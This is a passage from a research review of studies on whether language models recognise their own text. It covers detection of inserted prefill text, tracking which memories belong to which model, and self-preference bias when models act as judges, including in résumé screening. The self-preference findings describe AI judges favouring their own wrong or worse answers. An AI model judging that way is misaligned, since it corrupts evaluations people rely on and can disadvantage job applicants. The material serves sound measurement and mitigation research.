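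The part of the replacement that overlapped with the representations of surprise and entropy did not change the verdict, and the rest reproduced the whole effect. A model can therefore process its own text differently without using that difference when it reports on authorship. The researchers suggest this is why perplexity predicted the answers so poorly in Ackerman and Panickssery's study, although the two studies differed in their questions and used models of very different sizes.

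### Noticing inserted text with and without a question

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured how often newer models detect inserted text. They asked eight models everyday questions, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters, and kept only the questions where a model's preference was stable. They then inserted text favouring the option the model did not prefer and asked the model whether all of its earlier content was its own.

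Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% of the insertions, depending on where the text went, and never misclassified its own text as inserted, for a balanced accuracy of 55–68%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash also detected some insertions, while the other four models detected almost none. When the researchers let Opus 4.5 reason before answering, its balanced accuracy on the easiest type of insertion rose to 96%.

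Models also reacted to insertions that they did not report. In the setting where Opus 4.5 detected the most insertions, it returned to its usual preference in 48.6% of cases. But across models and settings, the rate of detecting insertions was almost unrelated to the rate of resisting them (correlation 0.08). Resistance mostly depended on whether the inserted text went against the model's preference, so it is weak evidence that the model knew who wrote the text.

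In another test, models saw full records of agents fixing software bugs and judged whether the assistant's messages in them were their own. A third test used ordinary conversations in which the researchers had replaced one assistant reply. Models rated from 0 to 100 how likely this reply was to have come from a different source. The score is the probability that a model rates a replaced reply higher than an original one, so 0.5 is chance.

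| Model | Replaced replies, score | Bug-fixing records, question doesn't mention insertion | Bug-fixing records, question explains insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.80 | 52.7% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.76 | 77.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 | 53.7% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.66 | 42.2% | 58.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.59 | 55.0% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.36 | 51.2% | 48.0% |

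The percentages are balanced accuracies, and they vary widely with the wording of the question. Some of the apparent detection also had little to do with authorship. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to identify records as their own when the agent had succeeded, much like the quality heuristic. Opus 4.5 cited as evidence traces that the test software had left in some transcripts.

The conversations in the first column came from public datasets, so the tested model hadn't written the original replies. That column measures how well a model notices a change of source, which is a different ability from recognising its own writing. Some tested models also wrote some of the replacement replies, so part of the "foreign" text was their own.

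When Wang and colleagues asked 14 models to continue the altered conversations, without asking about authorship, fewer than 1% of any model's responses mentioned tampering. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the inserted reply was about LangChain, a programming tool. Claude Sonnet 4 put the probability of insertion at 100 when asked about it, but when asked to continue the conversation, it did so without mentioning the odd reply.

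### Sorting words by where they came from

A model may also have to remember which parts of a long conversation it wrote. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a test from human memory research. They gave pairs of words to six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. In some pairs, the model had to copy a second word that was already there, and in others it had to supply the second word itself. The researchers then asked the model whether the second word had come from outside or from the model.

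When the question came immediately, all six models identified their own words every time. They did worse on the words they had read, partly because they sometimes copied them incorrectly. The researchers attribute the perfect scores to the generated word still being in the context.

In the second experiment, the models went through 10 or 20 pairs in one conversation before answering any questions about sources. Accuracy fell to 48% on their own words, against 66% on words they had read. Without feedback on their answers, the figures were 38% and 76%, and most models were close to chance once the researchers accounted for their tendency to answer "from outside". One version of Gemma 3 27B misidentified the source of all its own words in 376 of 400 runs. Only Llama 3.3 70B could clearly tell the two sources apart.

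After the delay, the models' confidence no longer indicated whether an answer was right. Corrective feedback raised accuracy on the models' own words to 57% but lowered it on the other words, and it led Gemma 3 12B to systematically reverse its answers.

Single words carry no style, so the models could succeed only by finding where each word first appeared in the conversation. The experiment therefore tests whether a model uses the conversation record when it is available. Ranjan and colleagues kept the software's default context length, which may complicate the result because the earliest pairs would have dropped out of the prompt in any session that exceeded it.

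### Claiming a partner's memory

Some experimental systems let one model read another's key-value cache instead of exchanging text. *Mine or Yours?* (Xu, 2026) used this setup to test whether a model can keep track of which information belongs to which model. Two copies of a model each read a card about choosing a delivery service. One card might tell its holder to prioritize the fastest delivery, and the other the highest reliability. Only the partner's card mentioned a surcharge for Thursday deliveries.

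Xu then linked the partner's cache to the receiver's, at the same token positions. The receiver reported the surcharge correctly in every answer, so the link did pass on information. But when asked which priority it had received at the start, it gave the partner's in 49.3% of answers for Qwen3 4B and 49.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. It never did this without the link. A receiver that ignored ownership would also be wrong about half the time. Rewriting the partner's card in the third person, to state explicitly whose priority it was, made little difference.

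Other systems place the foreign cache in front of the receiver's own. With this layout, the rate fell to 5.0% in Qwen but only to 43.4% in Llama. Qwen still had not learned who owned what, because it named the partner's priority correctly in only 12.8% of answers, down from 17.3%. The receivers also couldn't tell when the linked memory belonged to someone else. With the partner's cache counting double, Qwen reported an inserted memory in 96.1% of answers, and in 93.9% when the linked cache was a copy of its own.

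A text message worked much better. When the partner sent a short written reflection signed with its name, neither model ever claimed the partner's priority as its own. Without the signature, Qwen did so in 14.6% of answers and Llama in none. The message differed from the cache in form, content and position, so the signature alone may not explain the result. Xu tested only two small models on invented tasks, but the experiment shows that a model can use information from another model's internal state without tracking whose it is.

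### What remains when a note returns as text

When the support agent writes its line about the enterprise plan, the session contains plenty of evidence that the agent wrote it. The invoice that prompted the guess is still in the context, the line follows from the agent's reasoning, and it sits in an assistant turn. If the application later reloads that session word for word, the model will compute the same activations and have the same evidence, although the word-pair experiments suggest that many models would use it badly.

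A memory system usually brings back only the line, without the plan that produced it, so the model has nothing to compare the line with. How surprising a word is also depends on the context. "Enterprise" may have been easy to predict after a large invoice, but without the invoice it is one of several possible plans. The agent's own sentence could therefore look less familiar in the new session than when the agent wrote it.

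Knowledge of style remains because it is in the model's weights. Llama 3.1 70B had lower entropy on its own answers even when they appeared in a user turn or with no formatting, so this signal does not require text to appear as the model's own reply. But the gap was averaged over full answers, and a gap of a few tenths of a nat would be hard to detect in a six-word note. Llama's entropy was also higher when it read text it had written under a different persona, and notes may well pass between sessions with different system prompts. *From Simulation to Enaction* did not test agents whose context mixes their own text with tool results and retrieved documents.

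## Measuring self-preference in judges

Self-preference is a bias only when a judge chooses its own outputs more often than their quality justifies. The rate at which a judge chooses its own outputs doesn't show whether it is biased, because a strong model should choose its own answers over a weak model's most of the time.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used tasks with checkable answers to test how much self-preference is justified. Eleven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families solved maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short Python exercises (MBPP+). Each then compared its answers with those of seven other models. Models that did better on a task chose their own answers more often (correlations of 0.77 to 0.82). They were also better at picking the correct answer when only one of the two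 was correct (0.71 to 0.90). In MATH500 pairs with only one correct answer, Qwen 2.5 72B was correct 97% of the time when it chose itself.

### Earned and unearned votes

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas that separate justified votes from unjustified ones. For each question, let *s* be the probability that the judge votes for its own answer over an opponent's, averaged over both orders of presentation. The self-preference score SP is the average of *s* over all questions.

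The formulas also need an oracle, meaning some outside way of deciding which answer is better. For a maths problem it can be the answer key. Let Acc be the share of questions on which the oracle puts the judge's own answer ahead of the opponent's. Acc describes the judge's answers and says nothing about how well it judges. The bias is the difference between the two:

bias = SP − Acc.

A judge with no bias and perfect judgment would vote for itself exactly as often as it deserved to. To see where a deviation comes from, let *E* be the earned self-preference, the average of *s* when the judge's answer is the better one, and let *U* be the unearned self-preference, the average of *s* when its answer is the worse one. Then SP = Acc · E + (1 − Acc) · U, and subtracting Acc gives

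bias = (1 − Acc) · U − Acc · (1 − E).

The term with *U* measures undeserved credit that the judge gives its own text, and the term with 1 − *E* measures deserved credit that it withholds.

Suppose a judge truly wins 60% of its pairs, and picks itself in 90% of its wins and 45% of its losses. Its score is 0.6 · 0.90 + 0.4 · 0.45 = 0.72. Its bias is 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12, which is the 0.18 from losses it counted as wins minus the 0.06 from wins it counted as losses.

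The total can mislead because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the same judge picked its own answer in only 70% of the pairs it deserved to win, its score would be 0.60 and its bias zero, although it would still choose its own answer in 45% of the pairs where that answer was worse. A judge that flips a coin can have a nonzero bias that has nothing to do with authorship. Its score is always 0.5, so its bias is +0.2 if it deserves to win 30% of its pairs and −0.2 if it deserves to win 70%. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on unearned self-preference.

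Other studies combine the same quantities differently, so a figure for "self-preference bias" means little without its formula. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) uses human preferences as the oracle. It takes how often the judge agreed with people when they preferred its answer and subtracts how often it agreed when they preferred the other one, which is E − (1 − U) in the notation above. The invented judge would score 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35 on this measure, nearly three times its bias of 0.12. GPT-4 scored 0.520, the highest in the study, while three small open models had negative scores because they underrated their own answers.

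Chen and colleagues call unearned self-preference "harmful self-preference propensity" and found that it was often higher in stronger models. When its own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU. Still, 97% of its self-votes on MATH500 were correct, because it was rarely wrong when the opponent was right. Suppose a model is right in 960 of 1,000 pairs with one correct answer. If it votes for itself in 95% of those and in 86% of the other 40, it casts 912 correct and about 34 incorrect votes for itself, so 96% of its self-votes are correct.

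### Comparing the judge with an equally wrong peer

A judge may choose its own wrong answer because the answer is its own, or because it can't identify the right one. A model that could not solve a problem is often poor at grading other solutions to it. Unearned self-preference, by definition, is measured only on questions where the judge did worse than its opponent, and so mostly on questions that are hard for the judge.

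Roytburg and colleagues remove this effect with a matched-peer baseline. For each question that the judge lost to an opponent, they look for other models that also lost to that opponent on the same question. They put a peer's losing answer in place of the judge's own and ask the judge to vote again. The question and the winning answer stay the same, but there is no longer an answer of its own to favour. The quantity of interest is the surplus

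Δ(x) = s(x; own answer vs opponent) − s(x; peer's answer vs opponent),

averaged over all such questions. If several peers fit, the researchers average over them. They then run a paired t-test, whose null hypothesis is that the judge likes its own losing answers no more than its peers' losing answers.

The invented judge picked its own answer in 45% of its losses. If it picks a peer's equally wrong answer 40% of the time, only 5 of those 45 percentage points come from self-preference. Then 0.4 · 0.05 = 0.02 of the 0.18 in undeserved credit would depend on who wrote the answer.

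### What is left of four earlier findings

Roytburg and colleagues applied this baseline to four earlier studies, using 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. Panickssery and colleagues' study used news summaries, and Chen and colleagues' used checkable tasks. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used open-ended tasks, including chatbot requests from the AlpacaEval set, German-to-English translation and questions that tend to elicit false answers. The fourth study, by Mahbub and Feng, used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages.

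For the open-ended tasks, the oracle was a majority vote of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. For the summaries it was GPT-5, with a prompt the researchers tuned against a small set of human judgments. The table gives example results. The peer rate is the judge's rate for its own losing answers minus the surplus.

| Judge | Task | Picks own losing answer | Picks peer's losing answer | Surplus (points) |
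|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Translation | 42.4% | 39.3% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH500 | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | QuALITY | 30.0% | 36.5% | −6.5 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (CNN) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

For Gemma 2 9B on AlpacaEval, the measured self-preference falls by about half, from 43.5 to 22.9 points. For Qwen 2.5 7B on QuALITY, it falls from 30.0 to −6.5, meaning the judge favored its own wrong answers slightly less than its peers'. Across the whole replication, 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and task still showed statistically significant self-preference, and in 21 it was zero or negative.

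The paper's abstract attaches the figure 89.6% to the findings that remain significant, but its introduction gives it as the average share of measured self-preference explained by the judges' uncertainty. The results support the introduction's version. In the 50 combinations outside news summaries, the baseline lowered the measured value by 89.6% on average, and the paper's conclusion states that 10.4% of the self-preference exceeds the control.

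This average gives every combination equal weight, and a single drop can exceed 100%. Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU went from 18.7 to −12.6, a drop of 167%, which offsets the results of judges that have a surplus. When the results are averaged in points instead, the judges in these 50 combinations picked their own losing answers 38.8% of the time, and the surplus was 4.8 points, about an eighth of that rate. Most of the judges were open models released in 2024, many with fewer than 15 billion parameters. The 10.4% is therefore a poor estimate for any particular judge, as the Gemma result shows.

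The baseline also changes which judges look most biased. On the Python exercises, Qwen 2.5 3B chose its own failing program about half the time, the highest rate of the 11 judges. It chose its peers' failing programs equally often, so it was close to guessing. Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own failing program only 25.8% of the time, but it chose its peers' only 15.5% of the time, and this surplus of 10.3 points was the largest on the task. A developer comparing the two models by raw rate would have picked the 72B model, even though it favours its own programs more.

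### Where the surplus is largest

Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the surplus tends to grow with the size of the model. The table shows it in percentage points.

| Qwen 2.5 model | AlpacaEval | MMLU | MATH500 | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | −2.3 | 2.8 | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| 7B | 4.9 | 10.3 | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| 14B | 9.2 | 12.9 | −2.8 | 6.9 |
| 32B | 11.9 | 17.1 | 12.4 | 0.5 |
| 72B | not tested | 19.3 | 20.0 | 10.3 |

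The increase is steady on MMLU and AlpacaEval but irregular on maths and code, where there is less data. The largest model got only 20 MATH500 problems wrong in the relevant way, and its surplus there ranged from 4.9 to 38.8 points depending on the opponent.

Across all judges, the surplus depended on the task. It was significant for all six combinations on translation and truthfulness, though in translation it was between 3 and 8 points. It was significant for five of eight judges on AlpacaEval, seven of eleven on MMLU and seven of eleven on code, but only two of eleven on maths, both Qwen models. The MMLU result surprised Roytburg and colleagues because its questions have definite answers. They suggest judges may prefer the persuasive style that their own explanations acquired in training.

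No surplus remained when GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 judged news summaries. Both models chose their peers' inferior summaries about 18 to 23 points more often than their own. GPT-4's peers included the newer DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, whose summaries may have been better than GPT-4's even though they lost to the same opponent. But GPT-3.5 also preferred its peers' summaries, and those peers were small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so this can't be the whole explanation.

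The baseline's weakness is that one of two "equally wrong" answers may be much worse than the other, since the oracle establishes only that both are worse than the opponent's. Roytburg and colleagues checked this in several ways. Judges and their peers had similar overall win rates, and leaving out peers from the same developer barely changed the results. They also kept only peers that had reached the same wrong answer as the judge, so that just the reasoning differed. Averaged over maths, MMLU and code, the surplus of Qwen 2.5 72B then fell from 12.8 to 7.9 points, while that of Qwen 2.5 32B stayed at about 12.

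A third version used only the two peers closest to the judge in overall accuracy. The surplus of Qwen 2.5 72B was again 7.9 points, but that of Qwen 2.5 32B dropped to 3.9, with a standard error as large as the surplus itself. For several models with a surplus near zero, the sign changed with the matching rule. The evidence that the largest Qwen model has a surplus is therefore good, but the evidence for the exact size of any surplus is weaker.

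Letting the judge reason step by step before its verdict had mixed effects. Chen and colleagues reported that longer reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. Measured against the matched-peer baseline, Llama 3.3 70B's surplus on MMLU fell from 23.3 to 9.7 points with reasoning, but Qwen 2.5 14B's surplus on MATH500 rose from −2.8 to 18.4.

### Answers of equal quality

Researchers can try to hold quality constant instead of looking at a judge's losses. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) uses the verdicts of third-party judges to control for quality. Roytburg and colleagues object that this method does not separate earned from unearned self-preference, and so does not show how much harm a measured bias does.

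*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares only answers that are about equally good. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the twenty, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on five criteria. Two answers to the same request count as equal if their average scores differ by at most 0.25, the smallest step on the scale. The researchers then showed each model its own answer beside an equal one, in both orders, and measured ρ, the rate at which it chose its own both times.

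As a baseline, they had the model compare pairs of equal answers by other models. They designated one answer in each pair as the target and counted how often the model chose the target in both orders. The bias is

β = ρ − ρ(baseline).

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of cases against a baseline of 43.4%, so its β was 0.307. β was 0.226 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.181 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.152 for Gemma 3 27B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer in both orders 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, so its β was −0.229. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three had a β close to zero.

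Yang and colleagues tested whether each model could recognise the better answer by giving it 100 pairs in which one answer was clearly better, with scores at least 2.5 points apart. GLM-4.5-Air, Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.2 3B picked the better answer only 51–55% of the time, so their bias values mean little. Among the 13 models that passed the researchers' threshold of 80%, six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four favoured others by more than 0.08 and three fell in between. The quality of a model's own answers did not clearly predict its bias. DeepSeek-V3-0324, an earlier version of DeepSeek-V3.2, was almost neutral at 0.024.

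Subtracting the baseline does not remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does because these preferences affect both measurements. They define the baseline over all ordered pairs, so each pair of other models' answers counts twice, once with each answer as the target. If the judge prefers the same answer regardless of which is shown first, exactly one of the two counts is a success. The baseline is therefore half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict in both presentation orders, and it can never exceed 50%. It corrects for judges whose verdicts change with the order, but it would be the same for a judge that consistently prefers long answers and one that consistently prefers short ones. A model that writes long answers and prefers long answers would therefore get a positive β without any particular preference for its own text.

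Whether two answers count as equal also depends on scores from GPT-5 and Gemini. Their scores correlated at 0.66, and three human experts agreed with the resulting classification on 79.8% of the pairs they checked, most of which were chosen to be hard. Claude's negative score could mean that it marks its own answers down, or that the two scoring models rate them more highly than it does. The breakdown by kind of request is unreliable, since the paper gives Qwen3 235B Thinking a bias of 0.86 on text generation in one table and 0.336 in another.

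Despite the different methods, some results agree with the replication by Roytburg and colleagues. Gemma and Qwen models favour themselves on AlpacaEval in both studies. Llama 3.3 70B had one of the largest surpluses in the replication, on MMLU, but a β of −0.151 on AlpacaEval requests. These results don't contradict each other, because they come from different tasks and definitions, but Llama 3.3 70B can't be described simply as a self-preferring judge.

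Yang and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias in the four models with the highest scores among those they selected for treatment. The judge chose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, rather than scoring each answer as a whole. The majority of these choices decided the winner. This lowered β by 31.5% on average, and by 69.9% for LongCat-Flash-Chat.

### Résumés by the judge and by people

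The largest figures for self-preference come from comparisons with human text. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, started from 2,245 résumés that job seekers had written before language models were in wide use. For each résumé, several models wrote a new opening summary from the other sections. The researchers asked the models to keep to the usual length of the human summaries, roughly 30 to 85 words. A judge then saw two summaries of the same candidate in random order and chose the stronger.

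Bias here is the difference between the rate at which the judge chose its own summary and the rate at which it chose the other. Since the judge always picks one of the two, a bias of 82% means that it chose its own 91% of the time. After a regression controlled for length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé, the bias was 67–82% for five of the larger models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. It was 28% for Mistral 7B, 12% for Llama 3.2 3B and absent in Llama 3.2 1B. In a smaller check, 18 human annotators each rated 30 pairs. The three judges tested still tended to choose their own summaries when the annotators preferred the human-written one.

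These results show a strong preference for the judge's own summary over the human one, but they don't isolate self-preference. The study has no matched-peer baseline, such as asking GPT-4o to choose between a human summary and one by DeepSeek-V3. If GPT-4o chose DeepSeek's summary as often as its own, the bias would be a preference for machine-written text in general.

The comparisons between models suggest this. With the same controls, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 15.5% over Llama's and by 12% over GPT-4o's. Llama 3.3 70B showed little self-preference, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own. When human annotators decided which summary was better, none of the three models had a statistically significant bias in its comparisons with the others. But that test was too small to settle whether they were biased. The estimate for Llama against GPT-4o was 12.9%, with a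 confidence interval from −21.9% to 47.3%.

The distinction may matter less for applicants. Xu and colleagues simulated hiring rounds in 24 occupations. Each round had four interview places and five candidates, each represented by one summary written by a human and one by the judge. The judge's own summaries were 23–60% more likely to reach the shortlist, depending on the occupation. Telling the judge not to consider whether a human or an AI had written the résumé lowered the bias from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% for Llama. Xu and colleagues present this as a way to weaken self-recognition, but the instruction mentions only humans and AI, so it may work by reducing a general preference for machine text.

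### Corrections to the model's own draft

Self-preference might also make a model resist corrections when it reviews its own drafts. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested this with IFEval, a set of requests with rules that a program can check, such as "respond in all capital letters". They collected drafts that broke a rule and paired each with an edit that, according to the checker, fixed the error without breaking another rule. The model that had written the draft decided in its original conversation whether to accept the edit. A model from a different family made the same decision in a new conversation, with the text introduced neutrally as a draft response. Neither model was told that a program had verified the edit.

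The measure is the difference in how often the two rejected a valid fix:

G = r(author) − r(fresh reader).

Across 85 drafts by GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B, the models rejected 15.3% of the valid fixes to their own drafts, while fresh readers rejected 20.4%. The gap was −5.1 points (95% confidence interval −12.9 to +2.7), which gives no sign that models defend their own drafts. Of the 39 reasons the models gave for rejecting fixes to their own drafts, 38 were objections to the edit, for example that it spoiled a limerick's rhyme scheme, and one was a preference for the original.

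Guey and Bougault keep the text and change the judge, so any difference in strictness between two models looks like an effect of authorship. The matched-peer baseline of Roytburg and colleagues avoids this flaw by keeping the judge and changing the text. All four of Guey and Bougault's models rejected 14–18% of the fixes to their own drafts, but the rejection rate of the fresh readers ranged from 9% to 44%. Llama's gap of −28 points therefore mainly reflects how strict its fresh readers were. Guey and Bougault say they cannot exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. They chose mid-tier models because stronger ones make too few mistakes on IFEval, so the result does not cover the large models in which Roytburg and colleagues found the clearest surplus. The result also concerns rules that leave little room for taste, and models could resist corrections to a draft's argument or style more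 strongly.

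## Whether recognition causes the preference

Some judges still favour their own text after researchers allow for its quality and the difficulty of the question, as Qwen 2.5 72B did against the matched-peer baseline. That remaining preference alone isn't enough to explain why a judge picks its own answer. Panickssery and colleagues proposed that models prefer their own text because they recognise it. If so, making models better at recognising their own writing, even by accident, would also make them less fair judges of it.

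Other mechanisms could produce the same data. On the familiarity account, a judge favours text to which it assigns high probability, which usually includes its own. It would then favour an equally probable text by any other author just as much. Language models may also favour model-written text in general. A judge would then prefer its own answer to a human's, but would rate another model's answer just as highly. Under the quality heuristic, the judge first decides that a text is better and then identifies it as its own, so the preference causes the apparent recognition.

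All of these would make recognition and preference rise and fall together, so a correlation between them is only weak evidence that recognition causes the preference. The more useful experiments change how well a model recognises its own text and then measure whether its preference changes too.

### Training models to recognise themselves

Panickssery and colleagues changed how well models recognise their own text by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on a small set of examples. For each of 500 news articles, they paired the model's own summary with summaries by two other models and a person, and trained the model to pick its own. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 went from close to chance before this training to more than 90% accuracy at recognising their own summaries of 500 other articles.

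The trained models also preferred their own summaries more. Across versions trained on 2, 10 and 500 examples, preference scores rose almost linearly with recognition scores. Training on one-sentence summaries also improved recognition on the longer highlights, and vice versa, and the relationship was nearly linear in both cases.

Fine-tuning might improve a model's summaries, which would justify a stronger preference for them. To check this, the researchers had judges compare summaries from before and after fine-tuning. Some training runs had damaged the models so badly that they wrote summaries containing only the characters "1" and "2". In the remaining runs, the new summaries got an average preference score of 0.46, where 0.5 would mean no difference, so the training hadn't improved the writing. This doesn't rule out the quality heuristic, because that depends on the model's own judgment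 of quality, which may be wrong.

Panickssery and colleagues also trained the models on tasks unrelated to authorship. Some versions learned to pick the summary that was longer, had more vowels or was more readable, while others learned to always answer "1" or to answer at random. All of them fell on the same line relating self-recognition to self-preference, which the researchers took as evidence that fine-tuning had not introduced a confounder.

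The control tasks can be read less favourably. The recognition and preference questions both show two summaries and ask for a "1" or a "2". A model that has learned to pick the longer summary may keep picking it whatever the question is, and its two scores would then move together because both reflect length. Recognition training could have a similar side effect if the model learns to pick summaries with a certain style and keeps picking them when the question is about quality.

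The researchers say that the correlation does not prove their hypothesis. Confirming it would require tools for tracing cause and effect inside a language model, which they say do not exist yet. More control tasks would help only up to a point. If a model recognises its own text by its length, training it on length should change both recognition and preference. Length would not be a rival explanation in that case, because it would be part of how recognition works.

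Their hypothesis is that models with better recognition show stronger self-preference, which also leaves open whether a model favours a particular summary because it recognised it. They examined this with Kendall's τ, a correlation between two rankings of the summaries, one by the model's confidence that it wrote them and the other by how much it prefers them. τ is 1 if the rankings match and 0 if they are unrelated. It was positive for every trained model, but better recognition did not consistently raise it. On one-sentence summaries, training on 500 examples of that kind raised τ from 0.41 to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 and lowered it from 0.73 to 0.58 for Llama 2.

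### Training models to claim another model's text

St. Amand and colleagues repeated the training approach with three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.0 30B. They trained each model on 100 examples of a given kind of text, half of them its own, and then tested it on formats and subjects absent from its training. Recognition generally improved on these as well. The models also favored their own text more when judging quality, by a median of 25 percentage points when they compared pairs and 7 points when they judged single texts.

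The researchers then used the trained models as judges in AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 varied requests. For each request, the judge ranked its own answer alongside the other models' answers. Its untrained version wrote that answer, so training could not have improved it. The researchers measured the change in the average rank the judge gave its own answers. If it ranked them fourth on average before training and third afterwards, the gain would be 1.

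| Model | Training task | Text whose rank changed | Gain in average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | recognise its own text | its own | 0.76 |
| Qwen 3.0 30B | recognise its own text | its own | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | claim Qwen 3.0 30B's text | Qwen 3.0 30B's | 1.14 |
| Qwen 3.0 30B | claim GPT-OSS 120B's text | GPT-OSS 120B's | 0.33 |

These gains come from training on pairs of chatbot answers in a user turn, the format closest to judging. After training on single texts, GPT-OSS's own rank improved by 0.14 and Qwen's by 0.37. Training with answers in assistant turns, or on other kinds of text, had weaker and less consistent effects.

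Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, ranked its own answers lower after five of the seven kinds of training. Yet when asked directly about quality, it chose its own text more often than before, by 31 points for pairs and 17 for single texts. St. Amand and colleagues suggest that the drop in rank may be noise, or that the smallest model could not apply a yes-or-no skill to ranking a list.

The last two rows of the table come from a test of whether recognition training makes a model favour text because it identifies that text as its own, or just makes it more sensitive to style. If GPT-OSS already liked its own style but often failed to notice it, learning to tell its text from Qwen's would help it act on that preference, whichever of the two it learned to claim. Training it to claim Qwen's text would then have left its preference for its own style in place or strengthened it. Instead, GPT-OSS moved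 Qwen's answers up by 1.14 ranks. Qwen moved the answers of GPT-OSS 120B up by 0.33 ranks after learning to claim them. The researchers used this larger model as the target because Qwen could too easily tell the 20B version's text from its own. In both cases the model's preference shifted towards the text it had learned to call its own.

At least two explanations remain. The model may favour Qwen's text because it now treats it as its own. Or training may have taught it to choose that text whenever it is asked about a pair, as could have happened with Panickssery and colleagues' control tasks. Ranking is a different format from choosing between two texts, which counts against the second explanation, but the gains were largest when the training format was close to judging. One test would be to train GPT-OSS to identify Qwen's text as *Qwen's* and see whether its ranking of that text rises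 as much. Neither kind of training in the study does this.

The experiments show that better recognition can produce a preference, at least in two of three models, but not that the preferences of released models arose this way. Released models often recognise a single text of their own barely better than chance, so they have little recognition that could cause a preference. St. Amand and colleagues think models might acquire the skill incidentally when developers train them on related tasks, so the link could matter more in future models. They did not measure whether the changed rankings were more or less accurate.

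### Rewording answers to hide their author

Panickssery and colleagues also suggested rewording a model's text until the model no longer recognises it, then checking whether the preference disappears. Mahbub and Feng (2026) did this in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Five models each picked an option and wrote a short justification. The same models then judged pairs of answers in which exactly one was correct, and Mahbub and Feng discarded verdicts that changed with the order of the answers.

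They focused on what they call harmful cases, where the judge's own answer is wrong and the competitor's is right. They asked each judge in a separate prompt which of the two answers it had written. Across 6,669 such cases, the correlation between claiming to have written the wrong answer and preferring it was 0.63. The quality heuristic would produce the same correlation, since a judge that mistakes its wrong answer for the correct one is more likely both to choose it and to claim it.

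The small rewording replaced two words in the judge's own justification with synonyms chosen by Llama 3.3 70B, which was not one of the judges. The change lowered recognition, mostly in the stronger models, and made judges more likely to choose the competitor's correct answer. Mahbub and Feng repeated the test with four more judges.

| Judge | Picks the correct answer in harmful cases: before → after | Recognises its own answer, all cases: before → after |
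|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8% → 33.5% | 8.3% → 7.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8% → 32.2% | 67.0% → 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% → 31.4% | 76.2% → 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% → 63.9% | 46.2% → 42.8% |

The two columns cover different sets of cases, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, Mistral's recognition barely changed while its accuracy as a judge rose by almost 7 points, so the change in recognition is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

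Clumsy synonyms could have made the judge's answers worse, which would justify its lower preference for them. Mahbub and Feng tested this by having the judges rate the same original and reworded answers when neither answer in the pair was their own. The rewording changed these verdicts much less. Thirty annotators also compared the two versions of 500 answers, with five people seeing each pair, and found no difference in quality.

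These checks separate recognition from quality but not from familiarity. Mahbub and Feng chose the method because small changes of wording raise a text's perplexity most for the model that wrote it, which some detectors of machine text use. Replacing two of a judge's preferred words therefore makes the answer both less familiar to the judge and harder for it to recognise. Other judges, for whom the original wording was less probable, would be less affected whether recognition or familiarity causes the preference.

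In the large rewording, each judge paraphrased the competitor's answer into its own style, to remove any difference in style between the two answers. Mahbub and Feng expected recognition and harmful preference to fall further, but both rose. They concluded that when the styles match, the judge chooses the answer whose content it agrees with, both when deciding which answer is better and when deciding which one it wrote. They call this remaining factor shared belief and think no rewording can remove it, because a judge can't separate its verdict from what it believes to be correct.

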